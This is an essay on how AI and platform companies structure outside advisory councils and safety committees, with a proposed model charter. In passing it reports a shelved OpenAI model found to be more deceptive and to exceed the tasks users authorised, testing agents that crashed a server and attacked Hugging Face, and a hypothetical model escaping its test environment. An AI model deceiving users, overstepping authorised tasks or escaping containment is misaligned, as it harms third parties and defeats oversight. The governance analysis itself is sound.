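Meta's most important policy change since the board began work came from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, not from the board. In January 2025 he ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, for example by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. Meta also stopped searching automatically for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

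Meta did not have to consult the board before changing its rules. In April the board said that Meta had acted "hastily" and made 17 recommendations. It asked the company to study how the new rules might harm gay and transgender users, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules.

Meta replied on 20 June, 58 days later and within its 60-day deadline. It answered both of those requests by saying that it was assessing feasibility. Nearly a year later, in June 2026, its table still listed the same answer. Meta had met its duty to reply without making a decision. The American nuclear safety board's procedure, by contrast, requires a yes or no.

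The board had no say in whether Meta adopted in the United States its Community Notes system, in which users add context to one another's posts, but Meta did ask for its opinion on expanding the system to other countries. The board advised Meta to hold back where the notes could put people at risk, and in June 2026 Meta agreed in part.

Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights, quoted in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, said content moderation at Meta has become worse since the board's creation. He said effective oversight would need the power to change how the platforms work. His complaint is about the board's limited authority as much as its independence. Members could not stop Zuckerberg from changing the rules, even though Meta can't remove them or take back the money that pays them.

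### The money runs down

In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to the trust, enough to fund the board through 2028, according to Reuters. That is less than half the sum announced in 2024. Reuters describes the earlier sum as at least $30 million a year for three years, but the board's annual report mentions a single contribution of $30 million.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had already told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. The sources said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and planned further cuts, that staff expected another round of layoffs, and that Meta was referring fewer cases. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body that would work for other technology companies. Kim (2026) pointed out that without the board, Meta would have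 no independent oversight body, soon after it had dropped its fact-checkers.

The board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, was more positive. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, he wrote that Meta had also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. But he was thanking a funder, and he didn't give the amount. His statement doesn't contradict Platformer's sources, since funding through 2028 leaves open what happens in 2029.

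No evidence links the cuts to any particular ruling. Platformer's sources mention shifting priorities and the cost of Meta's AI data centres, and Meta was cutting elsewhere too. But the motive makes little difference to the board's independence, because members can see that the company may decide their future within about two years and will have to judge for themselves whether a harsh ruling would affect that decision.

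The board is taking on new subjects while its funding shrinks. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the board's first case on how Meta disables whole accounts and its first decision on a celebrity endorsement faked with AI. In September 2026 the board criticised Meta for leaving two AI-generated videos of real people unlabelled. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* questions whether Meta cares what the board thinks about labelling, since Meta has not agreed to many of its earlier proposals on the subject. The board has also published a study of how language models treat political speech, but no developer has to respond to it, because the 60-day duty to respond covers only Meta's social networks.

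### The ethics-washing argument

Ethics washing means using the appearance of ethical oversight to gain trust without accepting restraint. Critics who accuse companies of it sometimes go further, and argue that a powerless council is worse than no council at all. The argument needs four premises:

1. The company picks the advisers.
2. It can ignore their advice at no cost.
3. Their names still make the public, staff and regulators trust the company more.
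4. People who trust the company put less pressure on it, and that pressure would have restrained it.

Even a weak council may do enough good to make up for the outside pressure it reduces. Suppose that pressure would stop 30 of every 100 harmful features without a council, but only 25 with one, because people relax. The council then has to stop five of the remaining 75 to make up for the loss. If it stops only two, the public is worse off than before, but if it stops ten, the public is better off, even though the company has gained some trust it didn't deserve.

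In his influential paper *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the legal scholar Ben Wagner argued that companies offer ethical commitments as an alternative to binding law and can choose whichever principles suit them. He proposed minimum conditions under which such commitments could be acceptable, including early involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, open procedures and a clear statement of how the commitment relates to existing law. None of the councils that Google, Twitter and DeepMind's founders arranged would have met all of these conditions.

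Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of 52 experts in a group that wrote ethical guidelines on AI for the European Commission. He helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he described how other members, many of them from industry, had the phrase removed. He concluded that companies encourage ethical debate to delay effective laws.

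Metzinger's group advised a government, so his account is only indirect evidence about company councils. The European Union's 2024 AI Act also weakens his account a little, because it bans certain kinds of social scoring, one of the practices on his list. The guidelines didn't prevent the law, but they may have delayed or softened it, which is closer to what he claimed.

### Replies to the argument

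In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies misuse ethics but objected to treating all ethical work as a sham. She argued that people need moral reasoning, among other tools, to criticise companies, and shouldn't abandon it just because companies also borrow its language. This is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish ethics councils on principle, but it isn't a reason to keep a particular council that has changed nothing.

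Axon's former advisers and the former chairman of DeepMind Health's reviewers have offered a more practical defence, listing improvements they credited to their councils. Outsiders can check several of the DeepMind Health improvements against the reviewers' published requests.

Insiders can also learn things that outsiders can't. The Oversight Board discovered that Meta's internal criteria for banning symbols linked to hate groups were much broader than its public explanation, and Meta told the board that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word. In her blog post *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), Joanna Bryson, who had sat on Google's short-lived council, regretted losing the chance to work with the company from inside. But this defence works only if members can pass on what they learn. Knowledge that stays inside a confidential council may improve its advice, but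 it doesn't help the public judge the company.

### Which features answer which premise

Having outsiders appoint the council directly addresses the complaint that the company picks its own advisers. Letting members choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do in consultation with the company, also helps, though a company that chose agreeable first members could still benefit from that choice for years.

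Advice is harder to ignore when the company has to reply in writing and the council has the right to publish. Secure funding lets members criticise the company without endangering next year's budget, but doesn't by itself make their advice harder to ignore, since Meta can refuse a recommendation however much money the trust holds. Fixed terms also protect individual members who criticise the company.

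Councils themselves can do most about the third premise, that a company gains trust it hasn't earned by appointing respected people. They can publish what they reviewed, what they didn't and which recommendations the company refused. If the company then announces that its experts helped shape a product, the council can say that it never saw the test results. Google's experience also shows that a council's members can reduce trust in a company, though a company could avoid that by choosing less controversial people.

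Members can reduce the risk that their council will weaken outside pressure on the company if they keep applying that pressure themselves. A charter could let them give evidence to legislators and support regulation the company opposes. If members tell a parliament that the council's powers are inadequate, the company will find it harder to use the council to head off a law.

### Whether councils reduce outside pressure

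No published study appears to have measured whether an AI advisory council makes people demand less regulation, so the fourth premise rests on evidence from related subjects. In the closest experiment, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict laws in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

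If people react to safety councils the same way, the critics are right to worry, especially once most large AI companies have one. But a council might reassure people less, because it promises only to give advice, whereas an environmental programme promises to reduce pollution by some amount. The survey respondents also answered soon after reading about the programmes and had not yet been shown a scandal.

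In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015), however, Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule argued that measures companies adopted for show had given outside monitors more influence. They followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that activists targeted often responded defensively, by publishing social responsibility reports or creating board committees on the subject. Firms that did so later became more willing to accept activists' demands. But the committees consisted of directors, who have formal power, and the firms that created them may have been more open to criticism to begin with.

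Research on content moderation suggests that naming experts earns a company some trust. Christina Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of other users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more. A company therefore probably can't win people over to a product they hate by mentioning its advisers.

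A researcher could test the premise by describing an AI company to several groups of people and asking each group how strictly the government should regulate it. The descriptions would differ only in whether the company had no council, a council it could ignore, or a council with secure funding and published replies. If the powerless council lowered support for regulation as much as the stronger one did, companies would have little reason to pay for the stronger one.

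## Connecting advice to people who can decide

Meta's Oversight Board has its own funding, fixed terms and a right to a reply, but Meta can still refuse its recommendations. If an advisory council's recommendations also go to the company's directors, the chief executive has to consider what they will do about them, because she can't refuse the directors' orders the way she can refuse the council's advice.

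Suppose an executive wants to launch a feature that would earn the company $10 million, but the council objects to a fault in it. If the directors halted the feature after the announcement, the company would lose those earnings and another $20 million in wasted work and embarrassment. If the directors don't know about the council's objection, she puts the chance of a halt at 5 per cent. Launching is then worth $8.5 million on average, so she launches. If the council has sent them its objection, she puts the chance at 40 per cent. Launching would then lose $2 million on average, so she fixes the fault first. The objection has changed her decision before the directors have voted on anything, and perhaps before they have read it.

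This works only if the directors would plausibly act on what they read. If the chief executive's staff summarise the objection for them, the chance of a halt might drop back to 5 per cent. A direct line to the directors also has drawbacks. Product teams may show the council less if they expect their early mistakes to reach the board. The chief executive may also propose more than she wants because she expects the directors to trim it, as in Levit's model.

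Directors are the most obvious people for a council to reach, but others also have power over an AI company.

| Who has power | What they can do | How advice could reach them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Delay a launch or dismiss the chief executive | The council sends them each recommendation | They work part-time and get most of their facts from management |
| A controlling foundation or trust | Choose the directors | The council meets its members regularly | Replacing directors is too slow to stop a launch |
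| A contract partner | Withhold money or technology | A contract ties payments to what experts find | The two companies can rewrite the contract |
| A regulator | Sue, or attach conditions to an approval | Advisers testify or report in confidence | It needs a legal reason to act |

### OpenAI's chain of decision

At OpenAI, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, with advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the non-profit foundation, can overrule that decision.

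Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the advisory group determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. But the campaign points out that a narrower policy OpenAI published in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, doesn't give the group these tasks. OpenAI wrote the narrower policy to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules, and the company can face penalties for breaking it. If the campaign's reading is right, OpenAI could bypass its advisers without breaching the policy that carries penalties.

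OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company's decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach either body.

The committee has a firmer legal basis. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. In exchange for this, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October that contains four important promises about safety:

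- The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

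OpenAI can end the memorandum only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court settles any dispute, and the foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware obtained similar commitments after a review that began in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

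OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions count as "safety and security". In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, says the term covers the effects of chatbots on mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

On that interpretation, the committee could have stopped OpenAI's adult mode. The well-being council unanimously objected to the feature in January 2026 and could have sent its objection to Kolter, but there is no report that it did, and OpenAI's public documents don't give the council a right to address the committee.

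### Whether the committee has stopped a release

The committee has asked OpenAI to delay at least two models, but there is no public evidence that it has ever cancelled one. In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said it had also asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, which delayed those models too. Kolter said management had not pushed back.

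His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but weaker evidence that it influences management, because he didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Management may have accepted the requests without argument because it had to, or because its own engineers wanted more time anyway.

The committee's questions have caused delays because its review comes before a launch. An outside council can ask for the same data, but the company can launch while the council waits for an answer. A council could get part of the committee's advantage without a veto if the company promised not to launch until it had answered the council's questions.

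In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Tests had found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed the tasks users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain is part of management, and neither Rai's report nor OpenAI's November account credits the committee with the decision. Kolter had testified four months earlier, so this can't have been one of the two delays he described. The committee could still have influenced the decision, either by objecting privately or because management expected it to object. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date the committee first discussed the model.

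The power to halt a release also does little to prevent harm before release. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to one of the company's cybersecurity tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. The committee's authority covers model development, so it could perhaps have demanded stricter safeguards during the tests, but only if it knew about those problems.

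Part-time directors could follow such events more easily if they had their own staff. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, especially if it could hire staff. By September 2026 his campaign had found no public sign that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Calvin isn't neutral, because he co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report and OpenAI had subpoenaed him during the Musk case. But OpenAI could easily refute the criticism by saying who works for the committee.

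### Christiano's vote

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and he votes in both. He can attend the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can therefore vote to halt a model, but he cannot vote on the company's budget or its choice of chief executive.

The distinction matters because nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people consider how the company can grow and decide whether the foundation should restrain it. Before Christiano joined, Kolter was the only director who sat only on the foundation's board. The 2025 undertakings required a second such director by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement about seven weeks early.

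Christiano also has expertise most directors lack. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. In his statement on joining, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates.

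Christiano can vote on the committee, while an outside adviser with the same opinion could only try to persuade Altman. But Christiano also has to persuade his colleagues. The committee had four members in November 2025. If all four still serve and it decides by majority, he needs two of them to agree with him.

Christiano probably gave up some freedom to speak publicly when he became a director, because he now has to keep the board's confidential business private. Kolter has already cited confidentiality when refusing to discuss the committee's decisions. As an independent researcher, Christiano could have criticised a launch on the day OpenAI announced it. A safety expert offered such a seat has to judge whether one vote on a committee is worth more than that freedom.

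Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests advanced models, but that job doesn't give him a second route for his advice. The foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government loses an experienced evaluator.

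### Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust advise the company's chief executive and also elect four of the seven directors who can dismiss him. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to CNA.

The trustees can't simply tell their four directors how to vote, because directors of a Delaware company must use their own judgement about what is good for it. If one of the four votes with the other three directors, the trustees' preferred outcome loses four to three. The trustees could replace that director when the seat next comes up, but Anthropic might release the model long before then.

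OpenAI's committee is better placed than the trust to stop a particular release, because it can act on the model under review. The trust has more scope to shape the board over several years, and it may also be able to block some releases, depending on what the undisclosed terms of its veto cover. Public evidence doesn't yet clearly show that either arrangement works. Kolter's account of the committee's delays lacks details, and the trust isn't publicly known to have used its powers to stop a release.

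An advisory council could help a trustee who isn't an AI researcher. Bernanke, for example, knows a great deal about financial crises but may find it hard to judge whether a test for deception is any good. A technical council that could write to the trustees directly would give them a source of information outside Anthropic's management.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Four of the six voted to dismiss him and said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The directors could legally have refused to take Altman back, but they would have been left with very few employees.

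The revolt was stronger because employees had money at stake. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered that sale. Together with the investors, they could ensure that the dismissal destroyed much of what the directors were supposed to protect.

The directors also doubted that they knew enough. Tasha McCauley, one of the four who dismissed Altman, gave video testimony that Musk's lawyers played at the 2026 trial. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said, according to Courthouse News. She lost her seat in the crisis, so she has reason to defend the decision, but a board that depends on the chief executive for information will struggle to oversee him.

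An advisory council of outside experts could have helped with this weakness by documenting specific problems over several months, which would have given the directors more to show the employees than a sentence about candour. This is speculative, because the dispute was mainly about trust in Altman and the evidence might not have changed many minds. Still, the case suggests that advisers can make formal power easier to use by giving directors reasons that other people can check.

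Employees are also likely to accept a delayed model much more easily than the dismissal of a chief executive they like. Engineers who worry about a model may welcome another month of tests, which is consistent with Kolter's testimony that management didn't push back. A committee that blocked a product that a share sale depended on might face a revolt more like the one in 2023. A board's legal power therefore better predicts whether it can impose a short delay than whether it can carry out a decision that threatens everyone's income.

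### Experts in a contract

A company that does business with an AI developer can also give outside experts leverage. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built artificial general intelligence, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The panel could not give either company orders, but its opinion would have been worth a great deal of money because of the consequences the contract attached to it. OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the declaration, and confirmation would also have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research.

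The panel appears to have lost this role before performing it. In April 2026 the two companies revised their agreement so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Once the payments no longer depended on artificial general intelligence, both companies had less need for experts to verify that it had been achieved.

A contract with a large customer could give a safety council leverage, for example by letting the customer suspend payments if the council reported a serious danger that the AI company hadn't fixed. The company would then have a financial reason to respond to the council. But the customer would mostly care about dangers to itself, and the two companies could remove the clause whenever both found it inconvenient. Requiring the council's consent would make the clause harder to remove.

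### Advice that a regulator might read

OpenAI had a strong reason to please regulators when its non-profit commission published its advice in July 2025, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing the company's restructuring. OpenAI had set up the commission that April to make non-binding recommendations on how its non-profit should spend its money, especially in California. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who ran a large health foundation. Their coordinator, Daniel Zingale, had worked for Democratic and Republican administrations in the state, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*.

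If OpenAI had ignored such well-connected advisers and they had complained publicly that it was neglecting its charitable purpose, the attorneys general would have had another reason to object to the restructuring. The commission didn't need any authority of its own for this leverage, since OpenAI couldn't know how much weight the regulators would give such a complaint.

But the timing suggests that the commission wasn't responsible for the most important change, which was OpenAI's decision to keep the non-profit in control. In May 2025, two months before the commission reported, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end that control. The Delaware Department of Justice says it did so after prompting from the two attorneys general. The commission's task was also charitable work rather than control of the company, as The Decoder pointed out when OpenAI announced the commission. The final memorandum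 with California doesn't mention the commission.

The commission probably had more influence on charitable spending. OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profit and community organisations in the same month as the commission's report. But the company may have intended to announce something generous anyway before the regulators decided. Comparing the fund with a plan for it from before April would show how much the commission changed.

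The attorneys general have more regular contact with OpenAI than most regulators have with an AI company. The California memorandum entitles the attorney general's office to meet senior people from the company every quarter and members of the foundation's board twice a year. It also requires 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain changes, including any that would end the foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors. If an advisory council could send that office its unresolved recommendations before each meeting, officials would know what to ask about.

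California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026. He said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No court has ruled on the case yet. The suit makes a council's threat to tell a regulator more credible, though Hugging Face had already made the best-known incident public without any adviser's help. Advisers would add more by reporting dangers that only insiders know about, but their confidentiality agreements may forbid this.

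### A written warning to directors

A council can also affect what directors have to do by law. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious risks. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors can breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system that brings such risks to their attention, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

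*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the first kind of claim works. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had received reports of contamination for years, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject, and no record of the warnings in its minutes. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The court didn't find the directors liable.

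Two years later, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 Max airliners. The shareholders argued, among other things, that the board had ignored the first crash's warning about the aircraft's safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Even a strong claim may therefore do more to take up directors' time and damage their reputations than to cost them money.

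A letter from an advisory council would matter most to the second kind of claim. Suppose a council writes to the directors that a model keeps escaping from its test environment and that nobody monitors it at night. The directors can no longer say they didn't know. If they never discuss the letter and the model then breaks into another company's systems, shareholders can use the letter as evidence that the directors consciously ignored the danger. If the directors question the engineers and decide for sensible reasons that the tests can continue, they have probably done their duty even if they turn out to be wrong. The law therefore gives them a reason to take the warning seriously, but it doesn't require them to follow it.

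No court is known to have applied this reasoning to an AI advisory council. The judge in the 1996 case called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Courts have also applied the duty mainly to companies that broke the law or neglected safety rules, and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking lawful business risks. A warning that the company was violating SB 53 would therefore be more useful in court than a warning that a lawful chatbot made teenagers lonely.

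The council should send its letter to the directors, because telling the chief executive doesn't necessarily tell the board. At Blue Bell, according to the complaint, management received the warnings but didn't pass them on to the board. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's established that a Delaware company's officers, like its directors, have oversight duties, including a duty to report serious warning signs upwards. A chief executive who kept a grave warning from her board could therefore be taking a legal risk. But shareholders would have to discover the warning before they could sue her for withholding it.

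Delaware law gives shareholders with a proper purpose a limited right to inspect minutes of board meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions. A council's letter is more likely to be among those papers if the directors formally consider it. The council could easily ask the board to put the letter on its agenda and record the discussion in the minutes, which would make the warning much harder to lose.

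### The White House accord

Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Such a committee would give safety a more regular place on the board, and an advisory council could send its advice there. The auditor could check whether management had done what it told the council it would do.

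The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for its agreements with embedded assessors, so it may already have had some effect. But OpenAI had promised to admit such assessors more than two weeks before the signing, and might have made the agreements anyway.

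Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees on safety when they signed the accord. It could change more at a company without one, but a committee can only be as independent as the directors on it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace any director, including those on a committee that hears a council's objection to his decisions.

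## What a council's charter should contain

A council can insist on seeing a test report or writing to the directors only if the company has given it the right to do so. Companies usually record such rights in the council's charter. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett and colleagues divide writing a charter into five choices. They use "ethics board" for any group meant to keep a company's conduct ethical, including groups that can make binding decisions.

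| Choice | Main options | Reasons they give |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, review releases and research papers, help assess risks, check how the company manages risk, interpret its principles, or hear whistleblowers | A release is one of the best moments to prevent harm, but other teams may check less carefully if they rely on the board |
| Legal structure | A separate organisation with a contract, or a group of employees | Outsiders are more independent and can hold the company to a contract; employees learn more, but managers can disband them |
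| Membership | The directors or a special committee pick the first members; members or directors pick later ones | Bad first appointments can sink the whole board, and a company that picks the replacements can change its direction over time |
| Decisions | A simple or larger majority; binding or advisory | Too high a threshold favours inaction; binding decisions do more, but few companies would accept them |
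| Resources | Money from the company, a trust or philanthropists; information from managers, staff or auditors | Direct funding gives the company leverage; managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative |

Schuett and colleagues don't recommend a single combination of these choices, because they think most of them depend on the company. They see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other checks, and they think this is worthwhile when the stakes are high. They rely on argument and a few cases, so their paper sets out options without testing which ones work.

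In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a newer and more demanding proposal. They want AI companies to start a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still reverse course, and what happened afterwards. The public would learn the name of any executive who overrode a warning. They concede that the governance theory behind these measures doesn't establish that they will work.

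### A model charter

In this model charter, later clauses depend on earlier ones. The council has to know about a plan before it can ask for evidence, and its advice has to be written down before the company can answer it. The time limits are examples suited to a product launch.

1. The company will consult the council before it allows content or uses that its rules have forbidden, launches a product for people under 18, weakens a safeguard, or finds a new use for a product the council has reviewed. The council may call its own meetings and raise any other safety question.
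2. The company will send the council its plan at least 30 days before it announces the decision or carries it out. If it must act sooner to stop harm, it will tell the council within two days.
3. Members may see the relevant test results, incident reports and draft plans, and may question any employee in private. The company will give written reasons for withholding anything.
4. The council will send written advice within 14 days, with the vote, its reasons, any dissents and the evidence that would change its mind.
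5. A named executive will accept or reject each part of the advice within ten days, in writing and with reasons. The company will not announce the decision or carry it out until she has replied.
6. The council will send the advice and the reply directly to the board committee responsible for safety.
7. The council will publish both when the company announces the decision or carries it out, or after a year if it does neither. The company may remove only personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and must give a reason and an end date for each removal. If the company breaks this charter, the council may say so at once.
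8. Members will serve one three-year term and choose their successors. The company may remove a member only for misconduct, and only if two-thirds of the other members agree. It will pay two years' budget in advance to an independent trustee, and will give a year's notice before closing the council.
9. A member who leaves may say publicly why she left, which advice the company rejected and whether it showed her the evidence she asked for.

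The evidence for these clauses is uneven, and nobody has tested the whole set.

| Clause | Failure it prevents | Main cost to the company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that require advice | The company never asks | Staff have to check plans against the list | Weak: a few cases of companies bypassing their reviewers |
| Notice | The company has already made a public promise | Up to 30 days' delay | Weak: contrasting cases at Axon |
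| Access | Members see only a presentation | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Moderate for finding faults, weak for changing major decisions |
| Written advice | Nobody can show what the council asked for | A document that could help someone suing the company | Weak; the FDA departs more often from divided committees |
| Written reply | The company launches without answering | An executive has to defend her refusal | Good that legal duties produce replies, unknown whether they change decisions |
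| Copy to directors | Managers filter the warning | The chief executive loses control of what the directors hear | Indirect: Delaware court cases and shareholder votes |
| Publication | The company refuses quietly | Embarrassment, and some help to rivals | Moderate: outsiders could check DeepMind Health's promises |
| Terms and money | The company drops its critics | Money it can't take back, and members it may come to dislike | Good that companies close unprotected councils, weak that protection improves advice |
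| Reasons for leaving | Nobody understands a resignation | The company can't keep the dispute private | Weak: one pause at Axon, with other possible causes |

### Hearing about decisions in time

The list of decisions that require advice has to be short. The Axon AI Ethics Board quickly found that it had neither the time nor the expertise to examine every product and update, so it chose to concentrate on AI products still under consideration or development. But if the list is too short, it will leave out decisions that matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A part-time council can't review all of those, so it also needs the right to raise subjects itself.

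Axon's record suggests that consulting advisers during development helps. In 2020 the company was developing Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars and its first product to read licence plates automatically. The board revised its earlier advice as Axon supplied new information, and after a series of meetings the company agreed to nearly all of it, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. But Axon announced a use for the drones that the board had never studied. The comparison is imperfect because Axon had already announced Fleet 3 and wanted advice on how to build it, whereas most of the board wanted the company not to go ahead with the drones at all.

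A company may also break a promise of notice when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that Axon's operating principles already required it to consult the board before going public with the drone plan. The members had written those principles as commitments from the company, and in 2019 they reported that Axon was following them scrupulously. When Axon broke this one three years later, they could do little except plead with the company and then resign. The model charter would have let them announce the breach the same day and keep their seats.

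Anthropic has agreed to give limited notice of model releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy at the time, under which executives who decided to deploy a model would share that decision with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The trustees would therefore hear before the release, but only after the executives had decided.

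### Getting an answer

Voting rules can determine whether a council gives any advice. Axon's board voted eight to four against the drone pilot, a majority of 66.7 per cent. If its rules had required 67 per cent, one of the thresholds that Schuett and colleagues mention, it could not have made a recommendation. A simple majority with published dissents avoids this and shows the company how divided the members are. Showing the split may make the advice easier to reject, but hiding it would mislead the executive who has to weigh the advice.

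Rosenbacke and colleagues want a serious failure to lead to a public review of how the company made the decision, including whether anyone answered the warnings in writing. They don't want the review to judge the executive by the outcome alone. That would encourage her to avoid every risk, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

Under the White House accord, the board's safety committee should be independent and receive reports from internal and external evaluators, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. If the council also sent its advice to this committee, the directors could compare it with the evaluators' findings.

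### Money and dismissal

Rosenbacke and colleagues judge an overseer's independence by who can dismiss it and who pays it. They propose that all participating AI companies pay into one fund, run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own overseers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also discusses using a fund to separate whoever pays for an evaluation from whoever carries it out. A single company can't set up a shared fund, but it can pay its council two years in advance, which is a weaker substitute.

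Protecting members makes it more important to choose the first ones well, because the company will find it hard to correct a mistake. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. Meta used such a committee for its Oversight Board.

### Adult mode under the charter

Rules are easy to fit to a dispute that has already happened. Applying the charter to two known disputes can therefore show where it would have mattered, but not how well it would work in one its drafters didn't foresee.

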